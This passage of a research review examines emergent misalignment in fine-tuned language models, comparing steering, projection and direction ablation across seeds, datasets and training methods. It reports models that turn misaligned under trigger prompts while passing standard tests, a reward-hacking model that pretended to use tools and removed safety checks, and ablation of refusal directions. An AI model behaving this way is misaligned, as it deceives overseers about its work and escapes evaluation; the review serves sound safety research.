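When researchers add or subtract a constant, the weights can still reach 10 by making up the difference. Projection prevents this because later layers receive 0 whatever the weights supply. Training then doesn't push the weights either way along the direction, and the model has to fit the data by other means or fail to fit it. This would explain why projection and preventative steering can both reduce misalignment while steering away increases it. It also makes it less surprising that the model doesn't learn the narrow task under projection.

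Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested part of this account. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly evil answers and measured the cosine between the training signal on the activations and the "evil" vector $v$,

$$C = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},\, v\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. A positive value means that training is pushing activations toward evil. It was positive in ordinary training and turned negative when they added the vector, as compensation predicts. The finished model's average score for evil, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 33 instead of 92. Adding a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil in place.

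Preventative steering also worked on a model that was already evil. When Grant and colleagues continued to train such a model on evil data, its score ended up 61 points lower with the vector added than without it. In the example above, the weights would already supply 10 and would fall back to 4 once the researchers added 6.

Compensation along the vector is only part of the explanation, though. When Grant and colleagues removed the component of the training signal along the evil direction, preventative steering became weaker but still gave some protection. The simplified example also can't explain why random pushes lowered misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, or why a push half as strong raised misalignment slightly more than the full one in the one 32B seed where they tried it.

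Preventative steering has a version of the narrow-task problem, because it can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues put every evil training answer in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective method should let the model learn. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals, compared with 50.8% after preventative steering. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil behavior, but it also blocked the capitals. Anthropic found little or no loss on MMLU, but that exam mostly tests what a model knew before the training, so it might not detect a failure to learn from the new data.

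Drake and Eberstadt attribute the differences in sign partly to the data. The harm in insecure code is hidden, and in their view a misalignment direction gives a LoRA model a shortcut to fitting it. If they remove the shortcut, the model learns the narrow skill properly. The harm in bad medical advice is obvious, and they think the direction is only one part of a larger solution there, so the model compensates when they push against it. Nadaf attributes the differences to the operation, since projection sets the component along the direction to zero, whereas subtraction can drive it far below zero.

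Nadaf's results support the second explanation, since risky financial advice is also overtly harmful and projection still eliminated the misalignment. But Nadaf used LoRA on a 14-billion-parameter model, while Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the direction during full fine-tuning of models of other sizes. To distinguish the explanations, someone would have to try projection, steering toward the direction, and steering away from it on the same model, with the same data and training method.

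The increase from steering away is also weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. If the weights learn to cancel whatever researchers subtract, they might do so even when the training data don't push the model toward misalignment. In the example, a model trained on good advice would ideally stay at 0, but if researchers subtracted 6, its weights would learn to add 6 back. Subtracting the misalignment direction while training on *good* medical advice would test this. If that model also became misaligned, the rise from 19% to 28% would be little evidence of how much of the original 19% depended on the direction.

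## The misalignment left over after removal

Some misaligned answers remained in every ablation experiment so far. The table adds a new result for Olmo 32B to the earlier ones, again without subtracting the results of a control fine-tune.

| Study | Misaligned model | Before | After | Removal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues, every layer | Qwen 14B, rank-1 LoRA | 17% | 0.25% | 98.5% |
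| Drake and Eberstadt, every layer | Qwen 32B, full fine-tuning | 21.4% | 3.1% | 86% |
| *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* | Olmo 32B | 4.48% | 1.30% | 71% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, most effective band | Qwen 32B, full fine-tuning | 21.4% | 9.8% | 54% |
| Nadaf, three layers | Qwen 14B, LoRA | about 28% | about 18% | 36% |

The Olmo model had learned from bad medical advice, and the researchers deleted a direction computed from its own answers at layer 32.

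The order of the rows doesn't show how well the directions explain misalignment, because the studies differ in their questions, judges, directions and layers. Nadaf used several sets of questions and doesn't compare rates even between those, only each result with its own control. The order also depends on the measure. The Olmo ablation had a smaller removal share than the every-layer ablation of Qwen 32B, but it left a lower rate of misaligned answers (1.30% against 3.1%) because Olmo gave so few to begin with.

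### Possible causes of a remainder

The simplest explanation is that misalignment involves more directions than the researchers deleted. They can test this by finding and deleting more, but a difference of means yields only one direction. Once they have deleted it, the average activations for the misaligned and aligned answers in that sample are identical at that layer, so repeating the calculation on the same activations finds nothing. They can instead sample new answers from the ablated model and compute a new difference, or look for the main directions along which the differences between individual pairs of answers vary.

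A backup route is harder to find, because it may be inactive until the ablation. Researchers would have to run the model on the same text with and without the ablation and look for directions or components that are more active with it. Deleting one of these along with the original direction should remove much of the remaining misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran a related test after misalignment returned during long training, despite their penalty on selected latents at layer 20. To check whether later layers had learned a new way to produce misaligned answers, they froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier ones. The misalignment still came back. They conclude that the model had probably found other ways to represent it at or before layer 20. However, these representations formed over many training steps, so the result doesn't show that a finished model already has alternatives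 when researchers ablate a direction.

Researchers may also have estimated the direction badly. Suppose the behavior depends on how far activations extend along a true direction $\hat u$, but researchers delete an estimate $\hat v$ whose cosine with it is $c$. For an activation $a\hat u$, the component left along the true direction is

$$\left(a\hat u - (a\hat u\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v\right)\cdot\hat u = a(1-c^2).$$

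A cosine of 0.9 leaves 19% of the component in place, and a cosine of 0.6 leaves 64%.

Researchers usually check a direction's reliability by splitting the answers at random, estimating the direction from each half and comparing the two estimates. Drake and Eberstadt did this for directions based on 38 to 177 misaligned answers and found a reliability of about 0.98, after adjusting for the smaller size of the halves. That much random error would leave at most about 4% of the component, far too little to explain why almost half of their medical model's misalignment survived removal. Directions from separately trained models agree less well, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so removing a direction taken from another training run would leave more of the component.

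Splitting the data cannot reveal a systematic error, such as a difference in style between the two sets of answers, because both halves would contain it. For this reason, Haseeb and Tahir use their direction only to trace which parts of a model contribute to it, not to measure misalignment directly. Estimating the direction a second way and comparing the share of misalignment removed with each estimate would help detect such an error.

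Separation between good and bad answers is a poor guide to which estimate of a direction to trust. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, which studied a different unwanted behavior in Llama 3.3 70B, a difference of means and a direction fitted by regression separated the answers about equally well. But when the researchers computed each direction separately on two halves of the data, the cosine between the halves was 0.82 for the difference of means and only 0.29 for the regression. Ablating the difference of means cut the bad responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. These are reductions of 57% and 78%, so with 50 prompts even a fairly stable direction gives an unstable estimate of the share removed.

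The model might also represent misalignment nonlinearly. Suppose it misbehaves when two features are both high or both low, but not when one is high and the other low. The average activation can then be the same for misaligned and aligned answers, making the difference of means zero even though the two features fully determine the behavior. One test is to train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the ablated activations. If only the nonlinear one can still separate misaligned answers from aligned ones, the activations contain information that a difference of means would miss. The model may not use that information, so testing whether it does would require a further intervention.

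There is little evidence on this for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* fitted a direction to predict how rewording a prompt or adding random tokens to it changes the harmfulness of the answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.75, and the researchers acknowledge that the underlying structure may not be linear. Noise in the scores would also lower those correlations.

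Finally, some of the answers still flagged after removal may not be misalignment caused by the fine-tuning. Judges sometimes flag harmless answers, and control fine-tunes give a few bad ones. Drake and Eberstadt's judge flagged 1.5% of the answers that GPT-4o considered acceptable, and their control fine-tune on good medical advice scored 1.0%. A baseline that small hardly matters when half of a 21% rate remains, but it could matter a great deal for Olmo. If a control version of Olmo also scored 1.0%, subtracting that baseline would raise the removal share from 71% to 91%.

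The best test of this is to apply the same ablation to the control fine-tune and measure the remaining rate. People can also read the leftover answers. The 9.8% in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment is about 78 answers, which one person could read in an afternoon. Relying on a judge alone is riskier. The judge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* scored answers for evil from 0 to 100, and its scores for 200 answers had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores.

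### Deleting more directions

Researchers could distinguish several of these explanations by plotting the leftover misalignment against the number of deleted directions. They would delete one direction, then two, four and eight, measuring the misalignment rate each time, and repeat the test with random subspaces of equal size.

If removing one or two directions lowers the misalignment rate to the control fine-tune's level, and the rate stays there as more are removed, a few directions are enough to account for the misalignment. A slow decline would mean that the misalignment is spread over many directions. A flat stretch followed by a sudden drop would suggest that backup directions compensate for the first ones removed. If the rate levels off well above the control's, the remaining misalignment depends on something outside the tested directions, perhaps in other layers. If removing random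 subspaces lowers the rate just as much, the ablation is probably damaging the model.

No one appears to have published this curve for emergent misalignment. The closest work is on refusal, including a 2026 paper by Wang, Miehling and colleagues. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* defines a behavior as *t*-dimensionally steerable if control over it improves as researchers use more directions, up to *t*, and barely improves after that. This must hold both for adding the directions to induce the behavior and for deleting them to suppress it. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended change.

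They compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One is the refusal of harmful requests, which models learn in safety training. The other is general refusal, which they produced by telling the models to decline everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. For each kind, they collected 200 contrasting pairs and extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five directions. They deleted these subspaces from the middle third of the layers.

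Deleting one direction was enough to suppress the refusal of harmful requests, and deleting more brought little improvement, but deleting even five failed for general refusal. In Llama, adding directions to induce general refusal largely stopped helping after three, so steering results alone would have suggested that three directions account for it. Yet deleting the directions did not suppress general refusal in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, deletion changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Deleting the directions for harmful requests also had little effect on general refusal, even though the two kinds of answer look much alike.

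In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured a longer curve and included random subspaces. Nakamura recorded how instruction-tuned models' activations on harmful requests differ from those of their base models, ranked the directions by how much of this difference they capture, and deleted the top ones from a band of middle layers. The table shows how many of 100 new harmful requests the models still refused.

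| Directions deleted | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, random subspace | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – | 96% |
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% | 1% |

A third model, Gemma 2 9B, almost stopped refusing after one direction was removed, and Qwen did so after about ten. In Llama, refusal fell, rose again at five directions and collapsed only at 20. Llama's removal share was 5% at five directions and 90% at 20, so a test that stopped at five would have suggested that these directions hardly matter. The confidence intervals for the refusal rate at three and five directions overlap slightly (71–87% and 85–96%), so chance may explain part of the rebound.

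Nakamura also deleted Llama's first five directions one at a time. Deleting the first lowered refusal to 84%, deleting the second left it at 99%, and deleting any one of the other three left it at 94%. So a direction can capture the second-largest share of the activation difference and have no visible effect on behavior. The collapse at 20 could occur because several directions can support refusal when others are missing, but Nakamura notes that the one-at-a-time results do not rule out other explanations.

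In the same Llama model, Wang, Miehling and colleagues needed one direction for refusal, and Nakamura needed about 20. They used different layers, but the main reason for the gap is probably how they chose the directions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless requests inside the instruction-tuned model, which targets refusal directly. Nakamura's ranking starts with whatever instruction tuning changed most, and a useful direction can be spread over many entries in such a ranking. In Llama, the cosine between Nakamura's top direction and the standard refusal direction averages only 0.34. The choice of directions can't be the whole explanation, since the average in Gemma is 0.39 and one direction was enough there. Still, a slow decline in misalignment as more directions are removed could mean either that many directions carry it or that the researchers ranked the directions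 badly.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) comes closest to a curve for misalignment. Gulati and Raval studied fine-tuned models that process images as well as text, and reported that the ten leading components of the activations hold 60 to 70% of the "misalignment information". But this is a share of the variation in activations, which may reveal little about behavior, as in Nakamura's Llama results. Concentration in a few directions is also common. Differences between English and French text, for example, occupy a similarly small part of the space. Such concentration doesn't imply a simple mechanism either, since a complicated computation spread across the network can produce a result that lies along a few directions.

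Drake and Eberstadt's medical model would be a good model for measuring the missing curve, because deleting one direction in the most effective band leaves plenty of misaligned answers from which to compute the next direction. Researchers should choose the directions on one set of questions, measure the curve on another, and report coherence at each step. They would also need many answers, because with 800 independent answers per step, two rates near 10% have to differ by about three percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more if the answers come from only eight questions. It would also help to test several random subspaces of each size, since Nakamura's random results for Llama go from 96% to 87% and back to 95%.

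### What kind of misalignment remains

A leftover rate of 10% could mean that ablation made every kind of misbehavior rarer, or that it eliminated some kinds and did not affect others. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI give some reason to expect that only some kinds are eliminated. They tested GPT-4o on a broader set of prompts covering several kinds of misbehavior, and called the resulting rates a misalignment profile.

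Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. Steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were less misaligned in every category, and their misaligned answers more often involved a desire for control or violations of privacy. Models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. Of these, the models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended illegal acts less often than those trained on obviously wrong ones.

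None of the fine-tuned models had a profile that matched any single latent's. This is evidence against the strictest version of the claim, in which fine-tuning only amplifies one persona. The result is compatible with fine-tuning amplifying a mixture of latents, and Wang and colleagues found some support for this. A latent for sarcasm in fiction, which can make GPT-4o give absurd answers, was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, and those models gave absurd answers more often. That comparison used one training run per dataset.

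If the toxic persona latent contributes to illegal recommendations but not to factual errors, deleting it could leave the errors in place. The eight standard questions would probably not reveal this, because few of them have a factually correct answer. Wang and colleagues found similar leftover misbehavior when they repaired a model trained on insecure code by training it further on good data. After 35 short training steps on correct health advice, its main misalignment score fell to 0.5%. On the broader prompts, every kind of misbehavior became less frequent, but after 180 steps some kinds were still more common than in the original model. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than one repaired with secure code.

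Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark, EMERGE, to measure such differences systematically. It has 3,202 test items on eight behaviors:

- abusive or toxic content
- anti-human sentiment
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination
- sycophancy

For each behavior, the benchmark compares the fine-tuned model with its parent and leaves out test items on the subject of the training data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the eight standard questions could have very different profiles. They trained each combination once, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs. But the matched control fine-tunes showed almost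 no misalignment on the same prompts, so the prompts did not cause the bad answers.

Running EMERGE before and after ablation would show which behaviors a direction accounts for. For dangerous content and three other behaviors, EMERGE counts a refusal as an aligned answer, so an ablation that made the model refuse more often would appear to remove misalignment. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, it excludes refusals. If misalignment fell only in the first group and EMERGE's separate measure of refusals rose, that would suggest the ablation had made the model more cautious rather than removed the source of its misalignment.

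### Whether a zero is real

A misalignment rate of zero means no sampled answer to a particular set of questions crossed the threshold. Nadaf got zero misaligned answers out of 2,100 after deleting the persona subspace throughout training. Those answers came from 83 groups of prompts, and no failures in 83 groups is compatible with failures on up to about 3.5% of similar prompts. If the 2,100 answers had been independent, the true rate would very likely be below 0.15%.

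The questions may also fail to detect the misalignment at all. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on automated tests. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it was considerably more likely than a control to pretend it had used tools it did not have, remove safety checks that got in the way of its task, and invent facts about events it could not know about. The toxic persona latent was also more active in this model.

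#### The reconstitution test

Nadaf proposes a test for whether an intervention has removed a disposition or only suppressed it. Researchers steer the repaired model along the original direction and find the smallest dose that brings misalignment back. If the repair removed the structure that responds to the direction, the model should need a larger dose, and its misalignment should rise more slowly as the dose increases. Researchers also repeat the procedure that originally found the subspace and check whether it finds the same one.

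Nadaf applied this test to a model whose weights had been edited so that certain matrices could no longer write along the persona subspace. The edit did not delay the return of misalignment, which began at a dose of 0.15, as in the unedited model, and then rose about 21% faster. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared, so the structure had re-formed without any further training.

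Nadaf attributes the failure to the choice of weights to edit, which overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The result therefore doesn't show that every edit would fail. In this experiment, Nadaf also measured only the model's preferences between fixed misaligned and aligned answers, and did not have a judge score answers the model wrote freely.

Most importantly, this was not the model that scored 0.0%, which was trained with the persona subspace deleted. Nadaf has not reported the reconstitution test for that model, so we don't know how easily its misalignment would return. If it returned at the usual dose, the training would have left the persona structure intact and only kept the model from using it by default. That would still be useful to a developer, but a weaker result than removal.

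#### Misalignment behind triggers

A model can also behave well on ordinary questions but remain misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several proposed remedies for misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat data. They then asked the eight standard questions, either as usual or with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. This format resembles the coding tasks in the training data but is unrelated to the content of the questions.

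| Model and share of insecure code | Standard questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing good data into GPT-4o's training almost eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions, but about a quarter of its answers were misaligned with the coding prompt. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good chat examples also behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

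The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual truthfulness, matched the original model's, so this test would not have revealed the problem either.

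These results also cast doubt on a standard control, which is training on insecure code presented as teaching material. In the original study of emergent misalignment, this presentation seemed to prevent broad misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues found substantial misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training when the test prompts included cues from the educational requests. A model fine-tuned on secure code or good advice is therefore a safer baseline for calculating leftover misalignment.

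None of these experiments involved deleting a direction, so they don't show that ablation hides misalignment in this way. Ablation may be less likely to hide it than retraining is, because ablation acts on every prompt, including those with triggers. But researchers usually compute the direction from answers to ordinary questions, and misalignment under a trigger might depend on a different direction. Nadaf's edited model did show an increased preference for misaligned answers under a trigger prompt, although Nadaf tested only one steering dose with that prompt.

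Researchers could test whether the trigger works through the same direction as ordinary emergent misalignment by ablating that direction in one of Dubiński and colleagues' mixed-data models, or in an open model trained the same way, and then using the coding prompt. If the misaligned answers remained, the share of misalignment removed on the standard questions would overstate how much of the model's misalignment that direction accounts for.

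## Consistency across seeds, datasets, training methods and models

Most of the removal shares so far were each measured on a single trained model. A few directions account for emergent misalignment in general only if the same test gives similar results when the random seed, the harmful data, the training method and the parent model change. The evidence on this conflicts, partly because there are two different ideas of what it means for models to share a direction.

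### Similar geometry and interchangeable effects

Two models' directions can be similar in geometry, which researchers measure with the cosine between them. They can also be interchangeable in effect, so that deleting model A's direction from model B removes as much misalignment as deleting B's own. Write $m_B$ for model B's misalignment rate, $m_{B,A}$ for its rate after ablating A's direction, and $m_{B,B}$ for its rate after ablating its own. The ratio

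$$T_{A\to B} = \frac{m_B - m_{B,A}}{m_B - m_{B,B}}$$

is 1 if the directions are fully interchangeable in model B, 0 if A's direction has no effect there, and negative if ablating it makes model B worse. The control fine-tune's rate cancels out.

A high cosine should lead to a high ratio, though not as high as one might expect, because ablation removes a fraction of the component equal to the square of the cosine. For example, a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of the component in place.

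The cosine similarity between vectors also does not always predict how steering with them affects behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In Qwen3.5 9B, vectors computed from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, but steering with them had no effect on behavior. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one shared dictionary. Steering with one latent caused several kinds of misaligned behavior, even though its cosine with an "evil" persona vector was only about 0.17, the highest of any latent.

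#### What whitening does

A cosine of 0.17 could count as a weak match, because it is far below 1, or as a strong one, because it is about ten times what two random directions in that model would typically have. The comparison with random directions is misleading, though, because activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Almost any difference of means picks up some of these high-variance directions, so two unrelated directions found this way can have a substantial cosine.

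Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the whitened cosine is

$$\cos_W(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}}.$$

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first of three coordinates and 1 along the other two. The vectors (10, 8, 0) and (10, 0, 8) have a raw cosine similarity of 0.61, all of which comes from the high-variance first coordinate. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 8, 0) and (1, 0, 8) and lowers the cosine similarity to 0.02.

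Whitening lowered the cosine similarity between directions in Drake and Eberstadt's data. The cosine between their directions for risky financial advice and extreme sports was 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. The cosine between the misalignment directions of the base model and the instruction-tuned model, both trained on insecure code, fell from about 0.80 to 0.31. They whitened using the covariance within each group of answers, so the difference between misaligned and aligned answers did not count as noise.

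Whitening doesn't settle whether one direction can replace another, which only a cross-ablation can test. The whitened cosine is better evidence about whether two directions pick out the same distinction, but ablation works on the ordinary activations, so the raw cosine determines how much of one direction is deleted when the other is ablated. If the part they share is mostly background variation, deleting it might have little effect on misalignment, or a large effect if later layers rely on it.

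### Training seeds

The random seed affects details of a training run such as the order of the examples. Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with five seeds and otherwise identical settings:

| Seed | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full fine-tuning, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 0.12% | 0.62% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 0.00% | 0.75% |
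| 3 | 2.88% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.00% |

With LoRA, four of the five seeds produced misalignment. The fifth produced one misaligned answer in 800, the same as its secure-code control. Anyone who had trained only that fifth model would have concluded that insecure code has no broad effect on Qwen2.5-32B.

The directions look more stable than the behavior, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 between seeds. But those cosines come only from the four seeds where training misaligned the model, so they show that it does so in a similar way each time it succeeds.

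The failed seed's activations shifted by 6.6 units along the misalignment direction, compared with 2.0 for its secure-code control and an average of 7.9 across all five insecure-code models. This model therefore moved most of the usual distance and still behaved well. Perhaps its answers got worse without crossing the judge's threshold, as happened at Nadaf's lower steering doses. The average alignment score would show whether they did. If they didn't, a shift of about this size along the direction isn't enough to cause misalignment in this model.

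Fine-tuning on bad medical advice gives steadier results. Across three seeds of full fine-tuning, the misalignment rate averaged 19.2% in the 32-billion-parameter model (standard deviation 2.6 points) and 24.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model (standard deviation 2.5 points). But Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction in only one of these models, so nobody knows how much the share of misalignment removed by ablation varies.

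### Datasets

Soligo and colleagues, who reported the 99% reduction in a Qwen model, also argued that different harmful datasets lead to the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li, Dai and colleagues, summarises their evidence as cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions. There is also evidence that the directions have interchangeable effects. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues took the direction from one fine-tuned model and ablated it from two others with the same parent model. Haseeb and Tahir describe the result as suppressing misalignment across models.

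Nadaf found similar convergence in three published models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The sharing index, which measures how much the models' activations shifted in the same direction, was 0.90, with a range of 0.84 to 0.94 over 24 layers. As a baseline, Nadaf used randomly generated adapters matched to the real ones, which is more careful than comparing with random vectors. These adapters scored 0.11, whereas simple geometry would predict 0.014.

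All of this evidence comes from advice datasets, which share a format as well as a tendency to recommend harmful things. Li and colleagues compared directions across formats. One of their datasets teaches a model to profess unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and is also known to cause emergent misalignment. Hunter, in a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, compared directions from Llama 3.1 8B models that three groups had trained. The table shows raw cosines:

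| Parent | Training data compared | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical and medical, two groups | 0.85 | Hunter |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Financial and sports | 0.75 | Hunter |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial | 0.77 | Li and colleagues |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | Li and colleagues |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | Li and colleagues |
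| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Financial and sports | 0.57 | Drake and Eberstadt |

Li and colleagues average their figures over layers. For medical advice and insecure code in Olmo, the cosine similarity stayed between −0.10 and 0.02 at every layer, so no choice of layer would have given a high value.

Nadaf's persona subspaces don't necessarily contradict this, although the core they share also captures 89% of the subspace for code. They come from the parent model, so they show only that it represents a reckless programmer much as it represents a reckless doctor. Training on insecure code might still change the model in some other way.

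#### Ablating with another dataset's direction

Li and colleagues tested the effect directly. They took Olmo 3.1 32B trained on bad medical advice and ablated one of two directions at layer 32:

| Direction deleted | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| From the same parent trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Deleting the code model's direction more than tripled the misalignment rate. The transfer ratio is (4.48 − 15.28)/(4.48 − 1.30), or about −3.4. The rate counts only coherent answers, so incoherent ones can't explain the rise.

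If the code direction were irrelevant to the medical model, ablating it should have left the misalignment rate near 4.5%, because the cosine between the two directions is near zero and the ablation leaves almost all of the medical direction in place. The rate may have risen because the medical model's activations were far on the aligned side of the code direction, so setting that component to zero pushed them toward misalignment. Researchers could check this by measuring where the activations lie, or by replacing the component with the parent model's average instead of zero.

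The experiment used one model and one layer, and Li and colleagues don't report a random direction for comparison, so it's unclear whether other directions would have had the same effect. Still, the result fits Drake and Eberstadt's finding that deleting a code direction from Qwen's medical model did not remove its misalignment. The direction from insecure code failed to substitute for the medical one in both parent models, though it made things worse only in Olmo.

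Advice datasets seem to lead to similar directions in a given parent model. There is much less support for the stronger claim that every kind of harmful training data leads to one interchangeable direction, and that claim is probably false.

#### Does the format of the data explain the disagreement?

Li and colleagues rewrote their datasets to separate format from content. For example, they turned bad advice about blood donation into a code function that returned the wrong eligibility rule, and the odd taste in music into the output of a function called `preferred_music_style`. They also turned insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for coding advice. For the same content, training on the code format caused less misalignment than training on the advice format, and changing the format lowered misalignment rates by 52.5% on average.

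Format also changed the directions. In Qwen2.5 32B, the directions for medical advice and for the same advice written as code had an average cosine of 0.46, ranging from 0.36 to 0.63 across layers. The directions for medical advice and unpopular tastes, which share a format but not a subject, had a cosine of 0.80. When the tastes were written as code, the cosine with medical advice was −0.12.

These results suggest that format explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. If only format mattered, the direction from medical advice should be equally far from the directions from medical code and from the tastes written as code. Its cosine is 0.46 with the first and −0.12 with the second, which suggests that content matters too. The most useful missing comparison is between the direction from medical advice and the direction from insecure code rewritten as advice. If format explains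 the disagreement, their cosine should be high, and each direction should work in the other's model.

Whitening complicates this account. Drake and Eberstadt calculated whitened cosines for all six pairs of their four datasets:

| Pair | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
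| Code and financial | 0.03 |

Here the strongest match is between code and medical advice, even though their formats differ, and two of the advice datasets hardly match. The similarity between code and medical advice ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 depending on the seed used for the code direction, but it was always higher than the other five figures. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Li and colleagues' raw cosines, so high raw similarity among advice models may come partly from background variation shared by their answers. The two teams used different parent models for the code comparison, so the simplest way to test this would be to whiten Li and colleagues' own directions.

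Hunter reports another pair of datasets that seem geometrically unrelated. The average direction for medical advice was at 100 degrees to the average for two models trained on profane and on malicious answers (a cosine of about −0.18). Yet adding the vectors from those two models to the advice-trained models worked fairly well, with an effectiveness of 57 to 64% on Hunter's measure. Adding the advice vectors to those two models was only 12 to 15% effective. Hunter concludes that there are several independent mechanisms, but an earlier passage in the draft describes a dominant shared component. Adding a vector also shows only that it can cause misalignment in the recipient model. Still, the asymmetry shows a limit of comparing vectors by cosine, which is the same whichever vector comes first and so can't predict which transfer will work better.

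### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The misalignment rate also varied with the training method, as the last column of the seed table shows. Averaged over seeds 1 to 4, training on insecure code with LoRA gave a rate of 3.41%. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.34%, barely different from the rate after full fine-tuning on secure code.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also used different training scripts and learning rates, so Drake and Eberstadt reran LoRA with the full fine-tuning script, optimiser and learning rate. LoRA still gave 3.50%, against 0.12% for full fine-tuning. They ran only one seed, but the result makes a technical artifact unlikely.

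The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because the fully fine-tuned models often answer ordinary questions with code. At seed 0, one of them did so in 702 of its 800 answers and gave only 87 coherent answers in prose. Code leaves little room to express misaligned views, so few of its answers could have counted as misaligned. A model fully fine-tuned at a lower learning rate gave 429 coherent prose answers, 7 of them (1.6%) misaligned, compared with 6.1% for LoRA at seed 0. Among prose answers, the difference is therefore about fourfold instead of tenfold.

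Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses a misalignment direction that the parent model already has. In line with this, misalignment fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 LoRA add-on to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. But when they lowered the learning rate, the rank-64 model's misalignment rose to 5.1% and the rank-1 model learned nothing. They therefore attribute the pattern to both rank and how far training had gone.

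They also measured how strongly the weight changes point along the misalignment direction. For LoRA on insecure code, this was 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for LoRA on secure code and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on insecure code. They had predicted the same pattern for an "evil" vector they built independently from prompts, but the pattern did not appear. This leaves open whether LoRA uses a general persona or a direction more specific to these models.

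When the training data is bad medical advice, the fine-tuning method makes little difference to the misalignment rate. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 25.1% of the time after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning. But the weight change from full fine-tuning is far from low-dimensional. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only its largest components, misalignment returned gradually as they kept more, approaching its full rate at 256. A single direction in the activations accounts for about half of this model's misalignment, but no single component of the weight change accounts for a comparable share.

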